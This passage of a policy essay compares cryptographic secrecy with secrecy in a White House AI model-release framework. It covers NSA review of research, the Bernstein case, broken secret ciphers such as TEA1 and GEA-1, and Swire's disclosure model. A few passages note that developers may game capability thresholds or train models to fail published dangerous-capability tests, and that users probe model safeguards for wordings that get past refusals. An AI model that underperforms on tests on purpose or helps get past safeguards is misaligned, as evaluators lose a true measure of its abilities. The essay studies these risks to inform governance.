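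The letter's signatories asked for information about the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", but conceded that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security. The request for operational details could conflict with that concession, since the operational details of a review might include how officials guard an unreleased model. The letter gives no test for deciding which details should stay secret.

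The signatories also did not argue that outside experts would find mistakes in the government's tests. They came closest to a security argument when they said that more public discussion would help the government keep its lead over China and promote safe models. Most of the letter's arguments would still apply even if the framework had no technical flaws.

A lawsuit may do more than a letter to get the framework released. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing to enforce a request for information about the framework. According to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), the group had made its request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and also wanted to know the legal authority behind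 the framework. The Act does not cover the president's closest staff, but it covers agencies such as the Treasury and the NSA, which had to design the framework under the executive order. Because the framework is unclassified, the government cannot rely on the Act's exemption for classified records, though it could try others, such as those for internal deliberations and trade secrets.

### Who gets to read the rules

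The competition argument is that secrecy favors companies that have seen the framework. Gold reports that only a few people had seen it by September and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of the discussions. A company that has read the rules can plan its launch around a review and press officials to change requirements it finds expensive. A company left out of the discussions learns of those requirements later or not at all. The signatories warned that this unequal access could strengthen the largest laboratories and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who oversee it.

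Schneier observed in 2004 that software makers wanted to keep flaws in their products quiet and that telephone companies loudly supported the proposal to hide their network failures. He concluded that secrecy served these companies' interests and not their customers'. A company's interest in secrecy is a reason to examine its security argument more closely, but it does not show that the argument is wrong, since a company can profit from a secret that also protects the public.

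For the White House framework, the harm to competition was still a prediction. The letter cites no company that had lost customers or delayed a product because it could not read the text, and officials had shown the framework to companies only a month earlier. The government could also address much of this complaint by giving every developer the same confidential briefing, though that would not meet the signatories' demand for public accountability.

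### Code as speech

American cryptographers can also appeal to their freedom to publish their own work. That freedom limits the government's power to stop an outsider from publishing a cipher, a list of security controls or an account of a flaw, but it does not give anyone a right to read a framework that the White House or a company keeps secret.

The dispute began because the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken the export law before dropping the case in 1996. In 1995, while the case was open, MIT Press published the program's source code as a printed book. Export rules issued in 1996 exempted printed source code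 but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the working program from it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, designed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, instructions in English and a paper about it. The State Department told him that he needed an export licence for all three, though it later exempted the paper. Posting the code online counted as an export if foreigners could reach it. Bernstein sued in 1995, and over the next two years a district judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

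The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against it by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It therefore considered the rules a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It also found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and did not allow courts to review a refusal. The dissenting judge argued that most people want encryption code for what it does and that exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

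The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. Less than five months later, in September 1999, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion (order in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Ninth Circuit, 1999).

New regulations gave cryptographers most of the freedom they wanted before the court could decide the dispute. President Clinton had moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, but the licensing continued. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government, and made most commercial encryption products much easier to export. The appeals court sent the case back to the district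 court that April. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the district judge held that he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The case ended without a final judgment that the Constitution guaranteed the freedom cryptographers had sought.

### Research papers and model weights

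Legal scholars think the speech argument applies strongly to AI research papers. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, but their paper *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that a law classifying private AI research would be a prior restraint and presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect academic work to receive the most protection and commercial research possibly less. They also think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss in readable code.

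It is more doubtful that the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that a programmer can quickly understand a small model's source code, while even an expert cannot read a meaning in the list of numbers that makes up its weights. He concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise classify sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher agree and compare weights to object code, but they overstate the precedent when they say that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection, because the court left that question open.

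Other lawyers and advocates are less willing to exclude weights from First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment warning that export controls on publishing weights might violate the amendment and hinder scientific discussion. He himself allows exceptions, for instance if a restriction stopped people from using a model at all, or if someone distributed weights as a political protest.

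The history of encryption may also be a poor guide to policy on weights, whatever the courts decide. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, advises caution about applying encryption's governance model to AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The faults the court found in the encryption rules suggest that those protections might be clear criteria for refusing a licence, a short deadline for the decision, and a prompt appeal to a judge.

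## The case for secrecy

Serious defenders of secrecy accept Kerckhoffs's principle. The NSA, the most experienced of them, builds its ciphers to stay secure even if an enemy obtains the design, but still classifies the design. It treats secrecy as an extra layer of protection, worth having as long as the cipher does not depend on it. People who want to keep parts of an AI security framework secret can make the same argument, along with some that are specific to AI.

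### Secrecy on top of a strong cipher

In 2005 the NSA announced Suite B, a set of published algorithms for protecting unclassified and most classified government information. One of them, the Advanced Encryption Standard, could protect even top-secret messages if the key was long enough. But the NSA protects a small share of especially sensitive information with Suite A, a set of classified algorithms that it does not intend to release.

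Its staff had long argued over how much the extra layer of secrecy was worth. By about 1980 some wanted to declassify the cipher machines that soldiers carried, since engineers already designed them to stay secure after capture. Their opponents replied that a machine might never be captured, or not until late. They also argued that a machine lost to one or two countries would remain unknown to some 160 others.

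The opponents' best argument was that secrecy might protect a cipher with an undiscovered flaw. Nobody can prove that a practical cipher is unbreakable, except one that uses a fresh random key as long as the message. The NSA approved a cipher when its own people had failed to break it, and it admitted that Soviet codebreakers might do better. But an attacker usually has to learn how a cipher works before looking for a flaw in it. NSA staff reasoned that if the agency could ever introduce a major system as a complete surprise, the system might be safe for years even with a fatal flaw they had missed. They conceded that the agency had never achieved such a surprise.

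Delaying an attacker is worth more to people who do not expect perfect security. David Boak told new NSA staff, in lectures later printed as *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), that the aim was to make breaking a message take more resources than the message was worth to the enemy. An artillery spotter's code, for example, only has to stay unbroken until the shell lands.

Classification can also make people guard equipment better. In 1974, during a military exercise in Europe, American counter-intelligence teams tried to get half an hour alone with ordinary radios and with NESTOR, a classified machine for encrypting speech. Within a few weeks they had gained access to dozens of the Army's radios but only one NESTOR. The Air Force did worse, and a team succeeded at three airbases in a row before a suspicious custodian checked its credentials. The classified equipment on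 aircraft was hardly safer than the radios beside it.

The NSA knew that secrecy had drawbacks. Troops in Vietnam had often left their NESTOR encryption machines unused, and people who wanted to declassify such equipment blamed the rules for guarding it.

### The NSA and the universities, 1977 to 1981

The NSA also breaks foreign ciphers, which gave it a second reason to discourage publication. A good published cipher protects everyone who uses it, including governments whose messages the agency would like to read. This hardly mattered while few people outside government studied cryptography, but in the 1970s university researchers began to publish important work.

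In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers scheduled a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods. Beforehand, Joseph Meyer wrote to the institute, warning that the talks might expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Admiral Bobby Inman, who directed the agency until 1981, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

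The symposium went ahead and the government did nothing. Still, faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers to make sure that the universities would support them. Pierce (1984) reports in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that Stanford's lawyers had told one student that the university might not pay for a student's legal defence as it would for a professor's.

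The next clash began in October 1977, when the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office formally ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. He could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he did. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. The NSA had asked for the order, as Landau wrote in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. After protests from the university and in the press, the Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978, and officials blamed a "bureaucratic snafu".

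Inman then argued the agency's case in public, which was unprecedented. In a 1979 speech that Foley (2019) quotes in *Regulating Contested Reality*, he said that some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little". The agency feared that published research would give foreign governments ciphers it could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the ones they already used, and help them attack American codes.

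Much of this harm would be irreversible. A government that learns of a flaw in its cipher changes the cipher, and the NSA loses a source it may never recover. American equipment was also slow to replace. Wallerstein reports that some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, while the agency was designing others to last until 2030. Prosecuting an author after publication could not recall the paper, so the NSA wanted to see papers before they were published.

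The NSA had little legal power to stop private researchers from publishing. In 1978 the Justice Department had advised, in an internal memorandum, that using the arms-export rules to do so was unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked universities for a dialogue and warned that he might otherwise seek a new law. At his request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

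The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because members felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they could not examine the evidence behind the NSA's fears. They accepted the need for some restraint as a working assumption and proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay, explaining its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, though authors and journals could still ignore the result. The NSA's director would choose two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three.

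Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and he expected voluntary review to lead to compulsory review. He also thought the NSA had misjudged the danger, because banks and other businesses were exposed to electronic spying and needed better ciphers more than the agency needed secrecy. Wallerstein similarly argued that too much secrecy in cryptology could harm national security by leaving business computers open to sabotage.

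The NSA objected to few of the papers it reviewed. By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, it had reviewed about 46 and found security problems in two, which it resolved with their authors. By 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500 papers. The agency would no longer give exact figures, but it told Landau that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had dropped a publication at its request.

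These figures suggest that most academic cryptography was harmless to the NSA. They do not settle the dispute with Inman, however, because the agency mainly feared that a single breakthrough would get past its reviewers while a journal was already preparing to print it. Outsiders do not know what was in the two disputed papers, so they cannot tell whether the system prevented serious harm.

Accounts conflict on how well the system worked. Pierce declared it a failure in 1984, citing a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, but Landau's later figures show that many took part. The system probably faded because its circumstances changed. Wallerstein had pointed out that the field consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. A single agency could read that many papers, but a voluntary system becomes harder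 to run as a field grows and its members no longer know one another.

Inman himself came to think he had worried too much. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him telling Stanford Magazine that he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their ciphers available.

### Thresholds, tests and lists of gaps

Some arguments for secrecy in AI have no close parallel in cryptography, because a framework measures models as well as protecting them.

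A developer that knows a threshold can stop just short of it. For example, a company could avoid the main duties in California's law by keeping its training compute just below the law's threshold. Capability thresholds have the same weakness. If a model counts as dangerous once it completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks, a developer that knows this can adjust its model until it completes 29. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder but not impossible. If a company asks the US government whether its model counts as covered, and the answer is yes for one version and no for a weaker one, the company learns roughly where the threshold is.

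Published tests become less reliable over time. If the questions and answers are online, they can end up in the next model's training data, even if nobody intends it. The model may then do well by remembering answers. A developer can also game a test for dangerous abilities, as Hall and colleagues feared, by training its model to get the published questions wrong while keeping the underlying skill. In both cases, the score no longer measures the model's actual ability. New questions solve the problem, but experts have to write them, and each set works only until it leaks.

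A list of a company's security weaknesses is useful to a thief until the company fixes them, which can take years if it has to rebuild part of a data centre to keep out electronic eavesdroppers. General lists, such as RAND's list of ways to steal model weights, are less dangerous because they do not show which methods would work against a particular company.

Some tests contain dangerous information. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, examiners need correct answers to compare with the model's, and those answers would also help someone make one. A test of hacking skill may contain working attacks on software that people still use.

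Results can also reveal how good the tester is. Around 1980, NSA staff had a reason for refusing to say whether they could break the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government published in 1977. Foreign governments would have learned an upper limit on the agency's skill from a "no" and a lower limit from a "yes". A cyber benchmark based on the NSA's attack methods would raise the same problem, because the questions would show what the agency knew how to do.

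These arguments support secrecy for thresholds, test questions, some results and unrepaired faults. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the rules on who reviews a model, how long the review lasts and what happens to a company that refuses. The White House could publish the procedural rules in its framework without revealing the classified threshold or tests. It declined to comment to Axios on withholding the framework.

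### Methods worth stealing

A reviewer who wants to judge a model's safeguards may need to know how the developer trained it, and that knowledge is itself valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work on model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of such advances. Theft of several years' worth of them could save a rival several years of research.

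A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model. A stolen training method is not a working model, but a thief with enough computers, data and engineers can use it in every later model. Training methods are also much harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a phone call.

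Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal such knowledge and consulted 20 experts, who worried most about employees who talk too freely at conferences, former staff, and recruits planted by a foreign service. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that employees see only what their work requires. The report has five levels of protection, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for weights.

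The example of an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, shows how the levels differ. She chooses training data and needs to know how another team's money-saving training recipe depends on that data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level, the other team's leader gives her a summary instead. At the third, the teams have codewords, and the summary leaves out the techniques and passes through a monitored channel. At the fourth, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. At the fifth, she does not know who works on the recipe.

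Each level is more demanding than the last. The first two require little more than ordinary good practice, and the third begins to slow people down. At the fourth, the company restricts employees' foreign travel, reviews what they publish and requires them to report relationships. At the fifth, it bans remote work on protected methods and may house staff on site. It also keeps researchers in the most sensitive compartments out of all the others, which is especially awkward in AI because good research often combines ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that defending against the most capable states required strong protection and that this would be very expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it.

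Compartments also have a downside for safety. At the fifth level, Dr. Chen cannot check the summary against the recipe, so she will probably build on any mistake in the summary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly address this by calling for an independent security assessment of each compartment, and for whistleblower protection from the second level up. But the assessors would look for leaks, not errors in the research.

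They also do not argue that companies should hide every method. They take no position on which ones to share, and note that some discoveries put a company ahead for only a few weeks.

### Enough reviewers inside the wall

The case for secrecy depends on the organisation having enough competent people inside to find the mistakes that public reviewers would have found. Those people must also be independent enough to report them.

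Few organizations were better placed than the NSA to test ciphers in secret. Landau thought it was possibly the world's largest employer of cryptologists, though the number was classified. Even so, Boak told the agency's cipher-checkers that they were "a mere handful" who had to outthink perhaps 100 times as many opponents. He also mentioned a system called ALLEGRO, which analysts broke as soon as they could study a reasonable number of real messages sent with it, but by then people had begun to rely on it.

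Officials who have authority but lack expertise make bad decisions about secrecy as well as security. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the US Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli scientists' method for proving one's identity without revealing the secret behind it. The scientists had been lecturing on the method in Europe and the United States since the previous summer, which the NSA's cryptologists knew but the Army's evaluators did not. After American scientists and a New York Times reporter called the NSA, the government lifted the order within two days. Landau could not confirm that the NSA had intervened, though the scientists involved were convinced it had.

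*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Systems whose overseers lacked authority, money or expertise got less compliance and left more gaps. The study also recommends openness towards the regulated companies, because they are more likely to follow rules they regard as legitimate.

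Finding expert reviewers is easier than making them independent. The 1981 study group gave outsiders a majority on its appeals committee, but a reviewer employed by the organisation under review has no such protection. Outsiders cannot tell whether the officials due to run the White House's reviews have the skill to find faults or the freedom to report them.

The condition is also easier to meet for some parts of a framework than for others. A government that keeps a data centre's alarm system secret can still have its own staff check it, but if it hides how an AI safeguard works, it shuts out many of the academics and firms that test such safeguards.

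## How long secret designs stay secret, and what hiding them buys

The NSA can keep a cipher secret partly because it controls the machines that run the cipher. In the 1980s and 1990s, the designers of mobile phones, travel cards and emergency radios also kept their ciphers secret, but manufacturers sold the equipment by the million. Four of these designs stayed secret for periods ranging from eight years to more than two decades.

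| Cipher | What it protects | In use from | Design became public | Advertised key | Real strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | Calls on GSM mobile phones | 1991 | 1994 (in part), 1999 | 64 bits | Best attack takes under a minute |
| CRYPTO1 | MIFARE Classic travel and entry cards | 1994 | 2007–2008 | 48 bits | Attacker can recover a key in under a second |
| GEA-1 | Early mobile internet traffic (GPRS) | About 2000 | 2011 (in part), 2021 | 64 bits | About 40 bits |
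| TEA1 | TETRA radios, mostly industrial | Mid-1990s | 2023 | 80 bits | 32 bits |

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but a flaw in the design can spare the attacker most of the search.

### How the designs came out

The A5/1 cipher encrypts calls between a handset and the nearest mast. Leurent (2022), in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, dates a partial leak of the design to 1994 and its reverse engineering (working out the design from the finished product) to 1999. In practice, eavesdroppers use tables that took about 2⁵⁷ steps to compute. That is a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once because phones everywhere use the same cipher.

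The cipher CRYPTO1 protected MIFARE Classic, a contactless card from the Dutch chip maker NXP. Transport operators used MIFARE Classic for London's Oyster card and the Dutch national travel card. In 2007 the researchers Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz polished the chip away layer by layer, photographed each layer under a microscope and read parts of the circuit from the pictures. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen recovered the cipher in 2008 by studying the messages that cards and readers exchanged. After one or two login attempts at a genuine reader, the group could calculate the secret key in less than a second and then copy a card.

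NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the university from publishing, although the group had warned both the company and the Dutch government months earlier. The court refused in July 2008. It held that freedom of expression protected the paper and that the public had an interest in learning about serious flaws in the chip. It said any harm to NXP would come from making and selling a faulty product, not from an article about the faults. As in the Bernstein litigation, the dispute was about an outsider's freedom to publish.

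The European standards body ETSI developed the GEA-1 cipher in 1998. Six organisations shared the work, which took 429 working days in total. Its evaluators reported that the cipher gave "an adequate level of security" against eavesdropping. In 2011 Nohl and a colleague broke it on stage in under 15 minutes, without publishing the full design or the details of the attack, and in 2013 ETSI barred it from new phones. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the first full public analysis, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, in 2021, after obtaining the specification from an anonymous source.

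Beierle and colleagues found a flaw in how GEA-1 uses its key to set itself up. The cipher runs on three registers, rows of bits that it repeatedly shifts and mixes. Two of the registers hold 64 bits in total, so they should have close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting positions, but the set-up procedure can reach only 2⁴⁰. An attacker who knows about eight bytes of the traffic can use this to find the rest in about 2⁴⁰ steps. The researchers tried a million random variants of the design, and none came close to losing as much strength. They concluded that the designers had deliberately weakened the cipher to satisfy export rules. French rules of 1998, for instance, did not require authorisation to use or import a cipher if searching its keys took no more than 2⁴⁰ trials.

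TETRA is a radio system for police, ambulance crews, soldiers, railways, ports and power companies. ETSI issued the standard in 1995 with four secret ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, for different groups of customers. Manufacturers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see them and promise to protect their radios against reverse engineering. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels recovered three of the four from an ordinary Motorola radio and its software (*All cops are broadcasting*, 2023). They used a programming error to take control of the radio's main processor. Then they measured how long a protected part of the chip took to decrypt data of their choosing, and used the timings to work out the key that encrypted the ciphers.

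### The arithmetic of TEA1

TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting. That leaves about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible keys, and a computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about four seconds. The same computer would need about 38 million years to try all 2⁸⁰ keys of the advertised length. Meijer and colleagues searched the 32-bit keys in 52 seconds on a single graphics card.

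ETSI denied that this was a backdoor and said that a 32-bit key had been appropriate in the late 1990s, according to Crypto Museum. The researchers responded by running their program on a laptop from 1998. A machine that tries only 100,000 keys a second finishes the search in 12 hours.

In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, told Zetter that export controls constrained TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 alike. Those controls explain why ETSI wanted a weak cipher for some customers, but not why the key was presented as 80 bits. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that a plain 32-bit key would have met the same rules without hiding the true length.

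The secrecy mainly kept the truth from customers. The operator of a pipeline or a port could read that TEA1 had an 80-bit key but could not examine the algorithm to check. Meijer and colleagues think hostile governments probably had the specification anyway, since spies, unlike academics, can ignore a nondisclosure agreement.

### ETSI opens its ciphers

In October 2023, about two months after the paper appeared, ETSI's TETRA committee agreed to publish all the ciphers that protect the radio link. ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy was common practice when it designed the first ones, and that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is in wide use. The decision covered the original four ciphers, three from 2022 (TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7), and the methods radios use to identify themselves and manage keys. The specifications came out in 2024.

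Cryptographers soon found oddities in TEA3, the version for emergency services outside Europe. Alich and colleagues showed that the 80-bit register holding its key splits into two 40-bit registers, so its contents start repeating after roughly 2⁴⁰ steps rather than the 2⁸⁰ or so possible with a better design. This would open about three-quarters of all keys to attack if the frame number, another input to the cipher, were at least 32 bits long. It is 29 bits long, and they could not break the cipher.

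The newer set also contains a weakened cipher, TEA7, which takes a 192-bit key but has an effective strength of 56 bits, the same as the older TEA4. Searching 2^56 keys takes a little over two years at a billion keys a second, and an attacker can divide the search among as many machines as they can afford. *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (2025) notes that the US standards agency NIST recommends keys of at least 112 bits.

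ETSI's decision left out some of the encryption in the radios. Meijer and colleagues had suggested that TEA1 users add end-to-end encryption, a second layer running from one user's radio to another's, but warned that they could not vouch for products that outsiders had no way to inspect. They later extracted one of these products from a Sepura radio. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) reported that it cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* listed this among six new flaws, including another that affects networks supporting TEA1 alongside stronger ciphers.

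### Secret ciphers that held

The four ciphers in the table are well known because they failed. A secret cipher that nobody has broken, or that nobody has tried to break, rarely makes the news. The table therefore can't show how often secret ciphers turn out to be weak.

Among the radio ciphers, TEA2 is the best example of a secret design that held up once outsiders examined it. Philips developed it in 1996 and 1997 for European emergency services, and Crypto Museum's *TEA2* describes it as arguably the most secure of the set. It had been secret for about as long as TEA1 when Meijer and colleagues extracted both, and they found no serious weakness in TEA2 itself. The NSA's once-classified cipher Skipjack also held up after the government published it. Suite A, the NSA's secret set, is not evidence either way because outsiders have never seen it.

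GEA-2, the successor to GEA-1, is harder to classify. Beierle and colleagues did not find the same deliberate flaw in it, but they could still break it in about 2⁴⁵ steps, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ needed to try every key. Their attack requires 1,600 bytes of known output from the cipher, though, which is hard to get in practice. Amzaleg and Dinur later improved on this work in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*. ETSI has since decided that smartphones should drop GEA-2 too, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*.

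ETSI's release of all seven TETRA ciphers comes closer to a fair sample, because it included strong ciphers as well as weak ones. TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 are far weaker than their key lengths suggest. A flaw in TEA6 makes searching its keys about 500 times faster, which matters little for a 192-bit key. Alich and colleagues report no practical attack on TEA2, TEA3 or TEA5, though they say that researchers had published almost no analysis of any of the seven.

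The three weak ciphers seem to be weak because ETSI wanted them to be, so they may not support the usual argument against secrecy, which is that it lets honest mistakes survive. CRYPTO1 may be an example of such a mistake. But in TEA1 and GEA-1, secrecy hid a decision that customers might have rejected if they had known. These two may have been kept secret because they were weak. The seven ciphers also come from one standards body working under one set of export rules, so they are not seven independent tests.

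A fair sample would list secret designs when organisations adopted them, before anyone knew which would fail. Analysts would have to study each design equally hard. They would also need to compare the designs with published ciphers of similar ages, budgets and legal limits, because published ciphers of the 1990s often had short keys too. Export versions of web browsers openly used 40-bit keys.

The sample would also have to record when an adversary first obtained each design, which is rarely known. Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and had found the same flaw in TEA1, but did not intend to publish it. If Meijer's team had chosen another project, people might still think TEA1 had stayed secret. The public record therefore leaves out designs that were broken in secret as well as designs that stayed secret,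 and nobody knows which group is larger.

The record is better evidence that people can extract a design from equipment they own. Extraction doesn't depend on the cipher's strength, and TEA2 was extracted as readily as TEA1. Even this evidence calls for caution, because people seldom publish failed attempts. Meijer and colleagues avoided radios that seemed to have the cipher built into the chip's circuits, because recovering it would have taken much more time and money. They also didn't try to extract TEA4, because Motorola offered no software containing it and few networks used it.

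### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy and cryptographers distrust it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) begins with the example of a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser. But if he escapes, or a companion sees him fall, they will know where to step next time, and once they tell others, the pit is useless.

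The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can share it. Secrecy helps most against a first attack. Firewalls, mass-market software and ciphers face many attackers, who can try with little effort and tell one another what they learn. When Swire wrote, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers a month, and a hidden trick that works only ten times is little use against that many attacks.

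A defender can make hiding useful again by changing the defence. If the owner of the path fills in the old pits every night and digs new ones at random, a map from the day before no longer helps, and every attack is like a first attack. Swire explains cryptographic keys in the same way. An attacker who learns one person's key learns nothing about anyone else's. But changing the defence takes work, and the new arrangement may be worse than the old one.

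Surveillance stays useful longer, because a burglar can break in several times without noticing a hidden camera. He learns about it only if the owner reveals it, for instance by publishing the pictures.

In the final version of his argument, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, Swire considers how much disclosure would help defenders as well as how much it would help attackers. Publishing military plans mostly helps attackers, while publishing open-source software mostly helps defenders. When both would benefit a good deal, as with warnings that pass between the FBI and the CIA, defenders have reason to share the information privately. If the information is already public, disclosing it makes little difference to either side.

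Security specialists objected when Swire presented the paper on a mailing list. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, noted that someone looking for flaws in a program usually has a copy and can run it as often as they like. The attack takes place on the researcher's own computer and never touches the defender's system. Aitel thought this made comparisons with pits and guards worthless. Swire replied that unlimited attempts were exactly the difference he meant. Swire had the stronger argument, but Aitel's point makes hiding look even weaker for anything attackers can buy, since the defender may not learn that anyone has tried.

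It is also hard to know how much attackers learn. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that a defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed that the amount was often hard to estimate. The model includes no numbers, so readers can use it to identify what favours secrecy in a particular case but not to estimate how many months a secret will last.

Some evidence suggests that secrecy delays ordinary attackers. Swire's interviews with network-security experts suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many intruders follow a script and give up when one step fails. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full and limited disclosure of software flaws. Full disclosure made a first attack more likely, and attacks spread faster and reached more targets. This supports keeping a flaw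 secret while engineers prepare a repair, but only weakly supports hiding a cipher for 25 years, when nobody is working on a repair and the likely attackers include governments.

### A radio cipher and a guard post

A cipher in millions of radios fails every one of Swire's conditions for useful secrecy. An attacker can buy a radio and experiment on it at home for years. If they succeed, they learn the entire design, which they can use against every other radio of the same type and easily share. The defender cannot easily change the cipher. Moving a network off TEA1 means updating or replacing every radio, with no secure way to run the old and new systems together during the move. Eavesdropping leaves no trace, so the network's operator doesn't learn from the attacks.

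Suppose instead that an army hides a guard post near a weapons depot. An intruder has to go there in person and may get only one attempt before the guards catch him. What he learns about this depot is little help at the next one. The commander can move the post tonight with a few hours' work. Secrecy is sensible here because publishing the post's position would help intruders and bring in few useful suggestions, since outsiders don't know the ground.

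The guard post can still become like the radio if it stays in the same place for five years. Delivery drivers and former soldiers will know where it is, and a patient enemy can watch the depot from a distance. Its location stays secret only while the commander keeps moving it and few people know the current position.

### Which parts of an AI framework attackers can probe

Of the six parts of an AI security framework, the safeguards on a public model are the most exposed. Anyone with an account can send thousands of requests, see which ones the model refuses and post a successful wording online. But unlike ETSI, the developer can see the requests and change the safeguards on its own servers without asking customers to replace anything. It loses both abilities when it releases the model's weights. An attacker can then test the safeguards in private, as Meijer and colleagues tested their radio,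 and the developer cannot change the copies already in circulation.

Some of the equipment that protects model weights is also on general sale. RAND recommends that a protected area inside a chip generate the key to a stored model, but other customers can buy and examine that kind of hardware. Motorola hid the TETRA ciphers in a similar but older and simpler protected area. An AI company should therefore assume that a capable attacker will learn how the chip works, even if the maker keeps the design secret. Each machine can have its own key, however, so learning the design need not reveal the key.

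The alarm settings, decoys and guard rotas of a single data centre are much more like the hidden post. Few people see them, an intruder risks arrest, and the company can change them often. Staff monitoring also has the advantage of Swire's hidden camera, since a disloyal employee may never find out how he was caught. Hiding the building's layout may also hamper the first intruder, but builders, suppliers and former employees will know it for years.

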